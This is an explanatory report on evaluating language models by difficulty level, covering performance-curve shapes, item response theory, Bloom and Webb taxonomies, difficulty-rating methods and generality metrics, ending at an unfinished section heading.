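# Evaluating language models by difficulty level: what the shape of the performance curve shows

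## Why results are reported by difficulty level

Researchers use a benchmark, a set of questions or tasks, to measure what a language model can do. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. Many benchmarks sort their tasks by difficulty, some into two or three grades and some along a finer scale, but the headline result is usually a single number, the share of all the tasks that the model got right. In evaluation by difficulty level, researchers measure the model at each grade and look at how its success changes from the easiest tasks to the hardest.

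In a hypothetical example of what the single number leaves out, three models take the same test of 100 easy, 100 medium and 100 hard tasks.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 95% | 60% | 25% | 60% |
| Flat | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Rising | 25% | 60% | 95% | 60% |

Each model solves 180 of the 300 tasks, so a ranking by average would show a tie. They tie only because the test has as many easy tasks as hard ones; *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats any benchmark as one particular spread of tasks over difficulty. If an office handed over its easy jobs, the staff would have to redo about 5 in every 100 with Falling, 40 with Flat, and 75 with Rising. For hard jobs the order is reversed. With Flat, knowing that a job is easy doesn't help the staff decide whether to trust the result, so they have to check everything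 equally.

The office example assumes that the office's jobs resemble the test's tasks and that the models' scores have the obvious explanation. Neither assumption is safe. A model that had memorised many common easy questions, and could do little else, would produce a falling curve. That curve would look healthy because most people would expect the same from a human student. A flat curve might come from a model that copes surprisingly well with hard tasks, or from a test whose "easy" and "hard" labels mean very little. The rest of this report examines what a reader can infer from each shape.

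### The basic terms

An item is one question or task in a benchmark. It can be as simple as "What is the capital of France?" or as involved as a request to repair a fault in a large piece of software, which may take the model dozens of steps. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI, lists benchmarks with both kinds of item and points out that the results can always be reduced to a table with a row for each model, a column for each item and a mark in each cell.

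A level is a group of items judged or measured to be about equally difficult, such as the 100 easy tasks above. The success rate is the percentage of those items that the model gets right. A single item can also have a success rate, since a model often gives different answers to the same question on different runs. If it answers correctly in seven runs out of ten, its success rate on that item is 70%. A performance curve plots the success rate against difficulty. The curve's general shape, which may be falling, flat or rising, is called its profile.

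The guessing rate is the success rate expected from random guessing, which is 25% on questions with four options. If the test consists of such questions, Falling's 25% on the hard level matches the guessing rate and gives no evidence of any ability at that level. If the model instead has to work out a number and write it down, guessing would almost never succeed, so 25% means that the model solved about a quarter of the questions. The same applies to Rising's 25% on the easy level.

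The floor is the range of scores near the guessing rate, where differences between models cannot show. One model may be close to solving hard chemistry questions and another may not understand them at all, yet both will score about 25%. The ceiling is the same kind of range near 100%. Two models that both score 99% on primary-school sums may differ widely in university mathematics. A level at the floor or ceiling still supplies a point on the curve, but that point is a poor guide to how far the model's ability falls short of the level or exceeds it.

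Generalisation is success that carries over to tasks unlike those the model was trained on. A model that has practised adding three-digit numbers has generalised if it can also add seven-digit numbers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The second is a more modest notion than generalisation, because a model could do equally well on both and still fail on dissimilar questions. A good estimate for the wider population therefore doesn't settle whether the model generalises.

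A model is brittle if its success disappears when a task changes in a way that should not matter, or becomes slightly harder. For example, it may solve a word problem about apples but fail the same problem about pears. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes an image recognition system that was excellent at sorting pictures into categories such as "ship" and "horse", but turned out to rely on the backgrounds and on watermarks that named the source of the picture. Performance curves show some kinds of brittleness better than others. If a model manages two-step problems but fails at three steps, the curve will drop sharply, though a sharp drop can have other causes. If the model fails when apples become pears, the curve may look normal, because both versions of the problem have the same difficulty level.

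Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. For example, a model may have learned from a web page that contains a competition problem and its worked solution, in which case its score partly reflects memory. One defence is to keep the test data from developers, as NIST does in an evaluation programme described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Another, which Stanford AIMS Lab describes, is to keep adding items that are newer than the model's training data. Contamination can also be uneven across difficulty levels. If a benchmark's easy items are clean and its hard ones are widely published, or the reverse, the shape of the performance curve will change.

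### The S-shaped curve

Many of the methods in later sections are based on the logistic curve, which can be illustrated with a high jumper. She clears a very low bar almost every time and never clears a very high one. At some height in between, she clears the bar on half her attempts. A few centimetres change her success rate a lot near that height, but hardly at all far below it.

For test items, one imagines that ability and difficulty lie on the same scale, so that it makes sense to subtract one from the other. The chance of success then depends only on the gap:

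chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

where e is the constant 2.718. If ability equals difficulty, the gap is zero and the formula gives one half. As ability rises above difficulty the chance climbs towards 1, quickly at first and then more and more slowly, and as ability sinks below difficulty the chance falls towards 0 in the same manner. Plotted against ability, the result looks like a stretched letter S.

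*The Basics of Item Response Theory* (Baker, 2001) gives the example of an item whose difficulty is 1. A test-taker with ability 0 has a 27% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 50% at ability 1, 73% at ability 2 and 88% at ability 3. To calculate the figure for ability 2, subtract the difficulty from the ability to get 1, raise e to the power −1 to get 0.368, and divide 1 by 1 + 0.368 to get 0.73. Ability increases by 1 each time, but the chance of a correct answer increases by 23 percentage points, then 23, then 15, and would increase by only 7 at the next step.

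The curve is steeper when an item separates strong test-takers from weak ones more sharply. If Baker's item were half as steep, the four chances would be 38%, 50%, 62% and 73%. Guessing raises the bottom of the curve. On a four-option question, the curve runs from 25% to 100%, and a test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time, halfway between the two. Item response theory is a statistical method that uses curves of this kind to estimate abilities and difficulties together from a table of right and wrong answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* applies the same formula to language models instead of pupils.

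Baker's curve plots one item across test-takers of different abilities, while a performance curve plots one model across items of different difficulties. The same formula applies to both. For example, a model with ability 2 has an 88%, 73%, 50%, 27% and 12% chance of correctly answering items of difficulty 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, respectively. Its curve has the same S shape as Baker's but falls as difficulty increases.

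The formula also shows why equal drops in percentage need not be equal steps in difficulty. Falling's success rate drops 35 points between easy and medium, and another 35 between medium and hard. If guessing plays no part and all the items within a level are equally difficult, its 95% success rate on easy items places them about 2.9 units below the model's ability. The medium items are 0.4 units below it and the hard ones 1.1 units above. The step from easy to medium is therefore 2.5 units, but the step from medium to hard is only 1.5. The steps differ because, near 100%, a large difference in difficulty changes the success rate by only a few points.

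Flat and Rising are harder to explain with this formula, which always gives a falling curve as long as one number represents a model's ability and the "hard" items have higher difficulty values than the "easy" ones. Flat's results would require all three levels to be equally difficult for it, and Rising's would require the difficulty labels to be reversed. Alternatively, one number may not be enough to describe what these models can do, and the hard items may require an ability that the easy items don't. The percentages alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

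### What "difficult" can mean

So far, "difficulty" has meant a position on a scale, with no explanation of what determines an item's position. In ordinary speech, the word can mean at least three different things: the kind of thinking a task requires, the amount of work it involves, and how often people or models fail at it.

NWEA's *Don't be difficult* (2025), a piece for schoolteachers from a publisher of school tests, gives the example of young children who have been to the zoo. Naming two of the animals takes only memory and very little effort. Naming every animal in the order the class saw them also takes only memory, but it is much more work, and more children will get it wrong. Saying how a lion and a giraffe are alike and how they differ takes more demanding thinking, yet most of the children could do it easily.

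Education researchers have scales that classify questions by the kind of thinking they require. One of the best known is Webb's Depth of Knowledge. *An Inside Look at Webb's Depth of Knowledge* (Webb, 2023) distinguishes four levels: recall, work with the relations between ideas, reasoning about non-routine problems, and reasoning of this kind that needs extended time. The top level therefore also partly reflects the amount of work. Webb uses the 37th digit of pi to show that the kind of thinking a question requires differs from how often people fail to answer it. Hardly anybody can supply the digit from memory, but doing so is plain recall. What a fossa eats is also a very simple question, but someone who has never had the chance to learn about fossas can't answer it.

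Failure rates are a useful measure of difficulty because they can be counted. Brophy (2018), in *Module 3e. Difficulty and Cognitive Complexity*, a guide for university teachers, calls an item easy if more than 70% of students get it right and hard if fewer than 40% do. But a failure rate depends on who is tested. By Brophy's thresholds, the benchmark's easy level is hard for the model called Rising, and its hard level is easy. A language model's training data covers many obscure animals, and there is no general reason to expect the model to get the same questions wrong as people do.

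Sources use different names for these three things. NWEA uses "difficulty" for the effort a task takes. *Complexity and Difficulty of Items in Learning Systems*, by Pelánek, Effenberger and Čechák, uses it for measures of students' performance, such as the failure rate, and counts the number of steps under "complexity", along with other features of the item itself. It is therefore safer to check which of the three a graded benchmark's levels track. If they track the amount of work, a falling curve may mean only that small chances of error at each step add up. If they track the kind of thinking, the same curve might mean that the model can recall but not reason. If they track human failure rates, a falling curve shows that the model and people tend to fail on the same items, but not why.

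Tasks also differ in how completely they are specified, which is separate from how hard they are. A specified task states its goal, its inputs and what counts as success, as in "Sort these forty invoices by date, oldest first." An underspecified task leaves out information needed to do it as intended. "Put the invoices in order" may mean by date, by customer or by amount, and someone who sorts them perfectly by the wrong one has still failed. The sorting takes the same work and the same kind of thinking in both cases. A fully specified task can also be hard, since a mathematical theorem can be stated completely and still take years to prove.

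An open-ended task has many acceptable results, and somebody must judge their quality rather than just check it. Open-endedness is different from underspecification, though people often confuse them. A request for a 200-word description of a bicycle, written in a friendly tone for first-time buyers, may leave out nothing important and still have countless good answers. "Convert this price into the local currency" has a single right answer, but nobody can find it without knowing the country.

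Pelánek and colleagues consider only what they call well-structured problems, which have clear instructions and a solution that a computer can check. This restriction is sensible for clean measurement and automatic marking, but in much everyday work the person asking leaves out details and several results would be acceptable. A model's curve on well-specified tasks is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a vague request, even one that requires no more work or deeper thought. If a benchmark's hard level contains more vaguely worded items than its easy level, the vagueness will make the curve fall, regardless of how hard the work is once the task is understood.

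## How tasks are given a difficulty level

Plotting a performance curve requires rating how difficult each item is. Most benchmark makers classify the kind of thinking an item requires, ask experts to grade its difficulty, count features such as solution steps, or check how many models fail it. Some score items against a written rubric or time how long people take to complete them. Because these methods use different information, the same item can rank near the bottom of one scale and near the top of another.

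### Kinds of thinking

Benjamin Bloom and colleagues published a taxonomy of educational goals in 1956, and Anderson and Krathwohl revised it in 2001. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) describes the revised version as a hierarchy of six levels of increasing complexity.

| Level | What the item requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Retrieving a fact from memory | Which ingredient makes bread dough rise? |
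| Understand | Working out or explaining a meaning | Why does dough rise faster in a warm kitchen? |
| Apply | Carrying out a known procedure | A recipe uses 7 g of yeast for 500 g of flour. How much yeast does 750 g of flour need? |
| Analyse | Breaking something into parts and finding how they relate | Here are a baker's notes on two loaves. Which difference explains why one stayed flat? |
| Evaluate | Judging against criteria | Which of these two recipes suits a beginner with two hours to spare? |
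| Create | Combining elements into something new | Write a recipe for a loaf that rises overnight in the fridge. |

On Webb's four-level Depth of Knowledge scale, naming yeast and scaling the recipe are both at the lowest level, recall, which includes routine procedures. Explaining the effect of a warm kitchen is at the second level, and finding out from the notes why a loaf stayed flat is at the third. A month of test baking to find the best temperature for the dough, with a written report, would be at the fourth.

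The recipe sum is therefore at the third of Bloom's six levels but at the lowest of Webb's. *EduEval* (2025), a benchmark for Chinese education, instead matches Bloom's application level with Webb's third level. It also criticizes Bloom's taxonomy for assuming a rigid progression and neglecting kinds of thinking that happen at the same time. Someone writing the overnight recipe, for instance, also has to remember what yeast does, calculate quantities and judge whether the result would work.

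A curve over either scale would show which kinds of thinking a model can manage, but existing benchmarks have few items at the upper levels. Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *LLMs Meet Bloom's Taxonomy*, mapped prominent benchmarks onto the six levels. Zhang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *From Remembering to Metacognition*, summarise the result as an emphasis on lower-order skills, with marked gaps in analysis, evaluation and creation, and they found a similar pattern when they labelled 23 benchmarks themselves. Remember and Understand items dominated most of the 23. A few exam-style collections had more items at Analyse and Evaluate, but Create was almost empty, so the upper end of a curve over these benchmarks would be based on very few items.

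The labels are also questionable. Zhang and colleagues had a language model assign them, then compared a sample of 800 labels with those from two other models and three human experts. Agreement was around 90% or higher, but they counted two labels as agreeing if they were no more than one level apart. By that rule, two people picking among six levels at random would agree 44% of the time, and someone who labelled everything Understand would be counted as agreeing on every item labelled Remember, Understand or Apply.

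One of their examples has a more basic fault. A multiple-choice question describes a teacher who develops a new class curriculum, and asks whether this makes the teacher a researcher, a curriculum developer or a facilitator. The reason given for labelling the question Create is that developing a curriculum means producing something original. The teacher does produce something original, but the test-taker only has to match a description to a phrase.

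People who label questions by hand don't all do it the same way either. Faraji, Molavi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification*, point out that the right label depends on the teacher and the course. If a class has just discussed why dough rises faster in the warm, a pupil can answer that question from memory. The researchers took five sets of labelled questions, 4,179 in all, and trained classifiers on one set at a time. They scored the results with F1, which penalises both wrong and missed labels and has a maximum of 1. The better classifier scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on unused questions from the set it was trained on, but its score fell by 0.28 on average on the other sets. Unfamiliar subjects and wording may explain part of the drop. GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, was more consistent across the sets, scoring 0.76 to 0.84 when the prompt included hand-picked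 examples and typical verbs from the set being labelled.

Even a correct label is a poor guide to how many test-takers will fail, as with Webb's 37th digit of pi. Zhang and colleagues place a question about whether it is clearly wrong to set a baby down after feeding it at the Evaluate level. They place a question about which vitamin cells need for a particular step in getting energy from sugar at the Remember level, though few people outside biology and medicine could answer it.

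*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) treats Bloom level and difficulty as separate settings. Its system, FLAME, uses language models to write multiple-choice questions from textbooks on machine learning and finance. The instructions for each question specify a Bloom level and a difficulty, but only some pairs are allowed. Questions at the Remember level can only be easy, and those at the Understand level can be easy or medium. Apply questions can have any difficulty, and questions at the top three levels can be medium or hard. These rules exclude hard recall questions, like the one about the vitamin, and easy evaluation questions, like the one about the baby.

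In early trials, most of the easy and medium questions were so simple that they hardly separated strong models from weak ones, even though the medium setting includes levels up to Create. Islam and colleagues therefore kept only hard questions, at the four levels from Apply to Create, and gave these 1,854 questions to twelve models. Accuracy was higher at Create than at Apply in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, though sometimes by only a point or two. It should have been lower if a higher Bloom level meant a harder question. On the machine-learning questions, for example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 72% at Apply, 76% at Analyse, 81% at Evaluate and 83% at Create.

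In a multiple-choice test, the model answers a Create question by recognising a good design rather than producing one, so these results don't establish that models find creating easy. Using the same "hard" setting for every level may also have reduced the differences between levels. Still, anyone who had used the Bloom labels as a difficulty scale for these questions would have drawn mostly flat or gently rising curves, and might have attributed their shape to the models.

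### Expert grades

An expert can grade difficulty directly by reading an item, usually along with its solution, and putting it into one of a few tiers. The expert can allow for things that a taxonomy leaves out, such as obscure vocabulary or a tempting wrong answer. MATH, a 2021 benchmark of competition problems, has five tiers taken from a website where students train for competitions. The tiers are relative to the subject, so the easiest problems in algebra and geometry are both at level 1, and a level 5 problem in an elementary subject may well be easier than a level 3 problem in an advanced one.

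GAIA, a 2023 benchmark for AI assistants, has three difficulty levels. Its makers used judgement to assign them, guided roughly by how many steps and tools (such as a web browser or calculator) the question writers needed. Level 1 questions generally take no more than five steps and one tool. Level 2 questions take about five to ten steps and a combination of tools, and level 3 questions can take any number of either.

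Problems within a single tier can vary widely in difficulty. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) took 1,324 MATH problems, all officially graded level 5, and sorted them into ten groups by how well existing models had done on them. When they tested two newer models, accuracy fell from the easiest group to the hardest.

Experts may also grade the subject matter instead of the question itself. Kordi and colleagues give the example of a question graded "post graduate" in GPQA-Extended, a set of difficult science questions. It asks for a distinctive feature of High Power Impulse Magnetron Sputtering, a technique for depositing thin films. One option mentions short, intense pulses of plasma, and no other option mentions pulses. Judged by models' results, the question is in the easiest tenth of its dataset. This may be because the technique's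 name gives away the answer, which a person with no physics could probably guess too.

A benchmark maker's intention is even weaker evidence of difficulty. FLAME's instructions were to make every question hard, but Islam and colleagues had a machine-learning expert and a finance expert work through samples, which took about 24 minutes per problem. The experts found that the questions ranged from easy to hard.

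### Countable features

A task's difficulty level can be calculated from features that anyone can count, such as the number of lines in the solution, the length of the question, the number of reasoning steps or the number of files a programmer has to edit. Anyone can reproduce the result, whereas two experts may disagree about whether a problem is hard. How closely the result is related to success has to be tested.

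Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, studied difficulty on 45,769 software issues, which are requests to fix or change something in an existing program. They used records of attempts by an agent, a system in which a language model, here Qwen3-Coder-480B, repeatedly runs commands and edits files until it marks the job as done. The agent made 4.8 attempts per issue on average. It succeeded every time on 49.8% of the issues, never on 32.5%, and sometimes on the remaining 17.7%.

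The researchers computed 54 features of each issue. Thirteen describe the reference solution, including how many lines it deletes and how many separate places it changes. Fourteen describe the project, including its number of files and folders. The other 27 describe the wording of the request, including its length and how many of its pronouns are ambiguous. The researchers trained a statistical model on 80% of the issues to predict success from these features, then used it to make predictions for the other 20%.

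For a randomly chosen pair of issues, one that the agent solved at least once and one that it never solved, the statistical model gives the solved issue the better score about 86% of the time (an AUC of 0.863), compared with 50% for guessing. Predicting the agent's exact success rate on each issue was harder, and the features explained only 41% of the variation. Part of the rest is luck, since the agent's attempts at the same issue sometimes ended differently.

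| Features used | Solved issue ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Wording of the request | 60% |
| Project | 84% |
| Reference solution | 85% |
| All 54 features | 86% |

The three most influential features were the reference solution's number of deleted lines, its number of separate edits, and the distance between those edits. The wording of the issue had little influence overall, but it mattered more for issues with a predicted chance of success close to the average. At least one wording feature was among the five strongest influences for 70% of those issues, compared with 7% of the hardest ones. A plausible explanation is that a vague request makes little difference if the repair is either trivial or hopeless.

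Al-Haque and Johnson present their method as a way to estimate difficulty in advance. That works for a benchmark, where a reference solution already exists, but the edits in a solution can't be counted before the problem is solved. The project features don't require a solution, though the 84% reported for them may overstate how well they predict difficulty. The researchers divided the data by issue rather than by project, with about 29 issues per project, so the statistical model could have learned which projects this agent does well on without learning what makes a project difficult. All the results also come from one agent, working mostly on Python programs. The researchers note that an agent that searches for files differently might do better on projects with many folders.

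Step counts also don't measure how hard each step is. A solution with ten routine additions has more steps than one with a single clever substitution, but most people would find the additions easier.

### Results from other models

A benchmark maker can base difficulty on which items models have failed, rather than predicting which ones they will fail. This method uses a table of right and wrong answers to give every item a difficulty value. But if only strong models attempted an item, its raw failure rate will make it look easier than it is.

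Item response theory corrects for this by estimating the models' abilities at the same time. Its one-parameter version, also called the Rasch model, uses the high jumper's S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)), with a separate ability for each model and one parameter, difficulty, for each item. Other versions add item parameters, such as a steepness or a guessing rate.

In a small hypothetical example, two models make many attempts at some of four items.

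| | Item A | Item B | Item C | Item D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 80% | 50% | 50% | not attempted |
| Weak model | 50% | 20% | not attempted | 50% |

Under this formula, the gap between ability and difficulty is the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate. The gap is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, for a success rate of 80%, 0 for 50%, and −1.39 for 20%. Only gaps matter, so we can choose one value freely, and we set item A's difficulty to 0. The strong model then has ability 1.39 and the weak model has ability 0. Both models' results give item B a difficulty of 1.39.

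Items C and D have the same raw success rate of 50%, but C's rate comes from the strong model and D's from the weak one. C's difficulty is therefore 1.39 and D's is 0. By the same formula, the weak model, which was not tested on C, should solve it in 20% of attempts, and the strong model, which was not tested on D, should solve it in 80%.

Each cell in a real table usually holds one right or wrong answer, not a percentage. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the whole table most probable. Suppose a model with ability 1 solves one item and fails another. If the solved item has difficulty 0 and the failed one has difficulty 2, the probability of this result is 0.73 × 0.73, or 53%. If the difficulties are swapped, the probability is 0.27 × 0.27, or 7%, so the first assignment fits better. When every model has answered every item, the one-parameter version ranks the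 items exactly as a count of failures would. It improves on the count when the table is incomplete, and it puts models and items on a common scale.

More flexible versions can produce strange difficulty estimates. Kordi and colleagues tried one in which an item can have a maximum success rate below 100%, even for the best models. It placed items that no model had solved near the middle of the difficulty scale. When every model fails an item, a low maximum explains the results as well as high difficulty does, and the table doesn't show which is responsible. The researchers went back to one parameter per item.

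A wrong answer key can also make an easy item look extremely hard, because models that answer correctly are marked wrong. Kordi and colleagues checked samples of their hardest items for such mistakes and found no systematic problem. In GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they identified five wrong keys, less than 4% of the hardest tenth.

### How far the methods agree

If experts, solution lengths and model results all put items in roughly the same order, the choice of method would hardly matter. Kordi and colleagues tested whether they do. They collected existing results from a public leaderboard, with between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each of six datasets, and estimated every item's difficulty with the one-parameter formula. They then compared the resulting order with the orders given by various human-based measures.

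The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if two measures put the items in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. These are the highest values that the researchers report, along with some of the low ones:

| Dataset | Human-based measure | Correlation with difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | Answer length | 0.56 |
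| GSM8K (school word problems) | Reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | Question length | 0.42 |
| MATH | Reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MuSR (puzzles in long stories) | Answer length | −0.13 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | Answer length | −0.28 |

Most of the other correlations were between −0.3 and 0.3. Suppose someone picks two items at random and guesses that the one with the longer answer is harder for models. If both measures have roughly bell-shaped distributions, the guess will be right about 70% of the time when the correlation is 0.56, and about 41% of the time, which is worse than chance, when it is −0.28.

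No measure of difficulty was reliable across datasets. Counting steps worked moderately well for school word problems and not at all for the competition problems. The researchers had Bloom levels, Webb levels and expert ratings from 1 to 3 only for ARC, a set of school science questions, and all of these correlated only weakly with difficulty for models. One third-grade ARC question, which asks what happens to a rolling ball pushed in the direction it is already moving, was in the hardest tenth for models, while an eighth-grade question about a drawback of dams was in the easiest tenth.

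Kordi and colleagues conclude that language models and humans find different tasks difficult. The evidence is weaker than the size of the study suggests, because none of its measures of human difficulty is based on how often people fail. Answer length is an especially doubtful measure on a multiple-choice test, where a long answer may just be a wordy option. People's failure rates might match the models' results better than school grades or step counts do.

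The study drew its MATH problems only from the top tier, so it couldn't test whether MATH's five tiers match difficulty for models. Correlations tend to shrink when a sample covers a narrow range, so the steps in MATH solutions might predict difficulty better across all five tiers. But a narrow range can't explain all the results, because MMLU-Pro runs from high-school to college material and its correlations were still mostly absent or negative.

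### When the levels come from the models' own failures

The low correlations seem to favour basing difficulty levels on model results, which at least reflect what is hard for models. But this approach is circular. If items are rated hard because models fail them, a falling performance curve follows from the definition.

*Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents CMiLBench, a benchmark that tests models in Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur at five levels of difficulty. For multiple-choice and similar items, the level depends on how many of 14 models answer correctly. An item is very hard if at most two do, hard if three to five do, medium for six to eight, easy for nine to eleven, and very easy for twelve or more. The researchers then evaluate the same 14 models, so the models' average on these items can't be higher than about 14% at the very hard level or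 lower than about 86% at the very easy one, whatever the questions are about.

The method would sort questions into difficulty levels even if they were all equally difficult. If 1,000 true-or-false questions were written in a language that none of the 14 models could read, every answer would be a guess. By luck alone, about 206 questions would count as hard, 576 as medium and 206 as easy, with six or seven in each of the two extreme levels. The models would average 32% on the hard questions and 68% on the easy ones. If they guessed again on the same questions, they would average about 50% at every level.

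One remedy is to set the levels with one group of models and draw the curve for another. Kordi and colleagues did this with two Qwen3 models that had played no part in the difficulty estimates. The two models' accuracy still fell from the easiest groups of items to the hardest, which would not have happened in the guessing example. The order of the items also barely changed when the researchers repeated the estimate with a random quarter, half or three quarters of the models, and each new order correlated with the original at 0.998 or better. Because the order was so stable, they could then train models on items of one difficulty and test them on others.

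Different models tend to fail on the same items, so difficulty for models is real in that sense, but it may be specific to models of a certain kind and period. Models learn from much the same public text and may share the same gaps, and the researchers warn that an item's difficulty could change as models improve. A falling curve for a new model on such a scale shows that the model resembles earlier ones, but not why they all tend to fail on the hard items.

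Levels that people set in advance avoid the circularity, because a model's results don't have to follow them. That makes a falling curve more informative but a flat one ambiguous. The hypothetical model Flat, for example, solved 60% of the items at each of the easy, medium and hard levels. If an expert assigned those levels, the expert's idea of difficulty may have no bearing on this model. Sorting the same 300 items by how often other models fail them might give Flat scores of 95%, 60% and 25% from the same answers.

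## From graded tasks to a performance curve

Once every item has a level, an evaluator can plot the model's performance curve by counting its successes at each level. Joining the points with straight lines keeps every bump in the data. Fitting an S-shaped curve smooths out the bumps, but it also imposes a shape that the data may not have.

The height of the curve at a given level is the chance that the model solves an item picked at random from that level. A height of 60% can mean that the model solves the same 60% of the items on every run, or that it solves each item on 60% of runs.

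The steepness of the curve shows how much the model's success depends on difficulty. If the curve drops from 95% to 5% between neighbouring levels, someone who knows which of the two an item belongs to can predict the result almost every time. If it drops from 65% to 55%, knowing the level hardly helps.

### Two agents with the same average

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, propose a way to measure how far up the difficulty scale an agent succeeds and how consistently it does so. An agent can be a person, an animal or a computer program. They start with a made-up test of 24 items, arranged as six tasks of four items each. Each task has low, medium or high difficulty, and the items come from four subjects, A to D. Two agents each solve 15 items, so both average 0.625.

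One agent, the specialist, gets every item in subject D wrong, even the easy ones. It scores 75% on three tasks and 50% on the other three. The other agent, the generalist, is reliable on easy items in every subject but fails on hard ones. It scores 100% on three tasks, 75% on one and 0% on two.

The variance in scores across tasks is misleading here because it ignores how difficult the items are. It is 0.016 for the specialist and 0.203 for the generalist, so the specialist looks more even. The specialist gets something right on every task, while the generalist fails two tasks completely. But ordering the items by difficulty shows that the generalist is more reliable on the easy ones. If subject D were percentages, the specialist would be unable to work out a 10% tip but might still solve a hard geometry problem, while the generalist could manage the tip and most other simple sums.

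### Capability, spread and generality

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use the name "agent characteristic curve" for what this report calls a performance curve. If ψ(h) is the agent's success rate at difficulty h, its capability Ψ is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, from h = 0 to infinity

An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 3 and nothing beyond it has a capability of 3. The next quantity, M, gives more weight to success on harder items:

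M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh, over the same range

Spread and generality follow from these two:

spread S = √(2M − Ψ²)

generality = 1 / S

The formula for spread compares the agent with an ideal agent of the same capability that solves every item up to its difficulty limit and none above it. For the ideal agent, M is exactly half of Ψ², so the spread is zero and the generality is infinite. If an agent solves fewer easy items and more hard ones, Ψ can stay the same, but M and the spread increase.

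Suppose that each difficulty covers two of the six tasks and one unit of the scale, and that the specialist does equally well at all three difficulties. The specialist's success rate is then 62.5% at each difficulty, while the generalist's is 100%, 87.5% and 0%, from easiest to hardest. Both have a capability of 1.875. M is the sum of the success rates, each multiplied by the midpoint of its unit (0.5, 1.5 or 2.5), which is 2.81 for the specialist and 1.81 for the generalist. The specialist therefore has a spread of 1.45 and a generality of 0.69, while the generalist has a spread of 0.33 and a generality of 3.0.

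The same calculation separates the three hypothetical models that tied at an average of 60%.

| Model | Success rates | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 95%, 60%, 25% | 1.8 | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| Flat | 60%, 60%, 60% | 1.8 | 1.47 | 0.68 |
| Rising | 25%, 60%, 95% | 1.8 | 1.89 | 0.53 |

The capabilities are equal only because the calculation stops at the hardest level in the test. Rising still solves 95% of the items there, so a test with harder levels would probably give it a much higher capability. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend a range of difficulty wide enough for every agent to succeed at the easiest level and fail at the hardest.

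Capability also differs from average accuracy in giving each level equal weight, however many items the level has. If a benchmark maker added 900 hard items to the original 300-item test, and Falling did as well on them as on the existing hard ones, its average would drop from 60% to about 34%. Its capability would still be 1.8, because its success rate at each level would be the same.

Suppose that an agent's curve falls from 100% to 0% and that its limit varies from item to item, perhaps because it is better at some subjects than others. Capability is then the average limit, and spread is the standard deviation of the limit. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove this for limits that follow a normal distribution.

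Spread has the same units as difficulty, so a spread of 2 might be large on one scale and tiny on another. The researchers therefore also define a normalised generality, which is 1 for an agent that solves everything up to its limit, 0 for one with a constant success rate, and −1 for one that succeeds only on the hardest items.

### Reading a steep fall

By this measure, a model that solves nearly everything up to some difficulty and then fails abruptly has high generality, even if its limit is low, so the sudden collapse is not a sign of brittleness. A model that scores 60% at every level has patchy ability rather than robustness, because it fails on many items that are easier than others it can solve. The model with the abrupt limit is also easier to use safely, because anyone who knows its limit and an item's difficulty can tell whether to rely on it.

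A steep drop alone doesn't guarantee a small spread. An agent that solves 50% of tasks at each difficulty up to 6 and none beyond that has a capability of 3, the same as an agent that solves everything up to difficulty 3 and nothing harder. Both curves drop vertically, but the first has a spread of 3 and the second has a spread of zero. For the spread to be small, the curve must also be close to 100% before it falls.

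Real curves are often too jagged to have a single slope, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn against calculating generality from the slope. They compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on puzzles that involve finding the missing letter in a series. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions, such as series that skip the same number of letters each time, had high capability but lower generality than most of the people. They solved some difficult series of that type but failed on simple series with a different pattern.

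Besides patchy ability, a flat curve could also come from an agent that succeeds by luck on 60% of items, or from a difficulty scale that doesn't suit the agent. In one experiment that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reanalysed, ten rats had to tell a new smell from one they had met before, with up to 72 smells to remember. If rats had a fixed memory capacity, their success would collapse once the number of smells exceeded it. Most of the curves were nearly flat, and the researchers took this as a reason to doubt the fixed capacity.

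Changing the difficulty scale can also change the same agents' generality scores. The researchers examined 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species, and rated the difficulty of each flower in two ways. One rating was the number of its most similar flowers that belonged to a different species, and the other was the number of conditions a decision tree needed to classify it. The average normalised generality was 0.75 with the first rating and 0.84 with the second. A generality score therefore describes an agent on a particular difficulty scale, and a poorly chosen scale makes the score less meaningful.

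### ADeLe's eighteen scales

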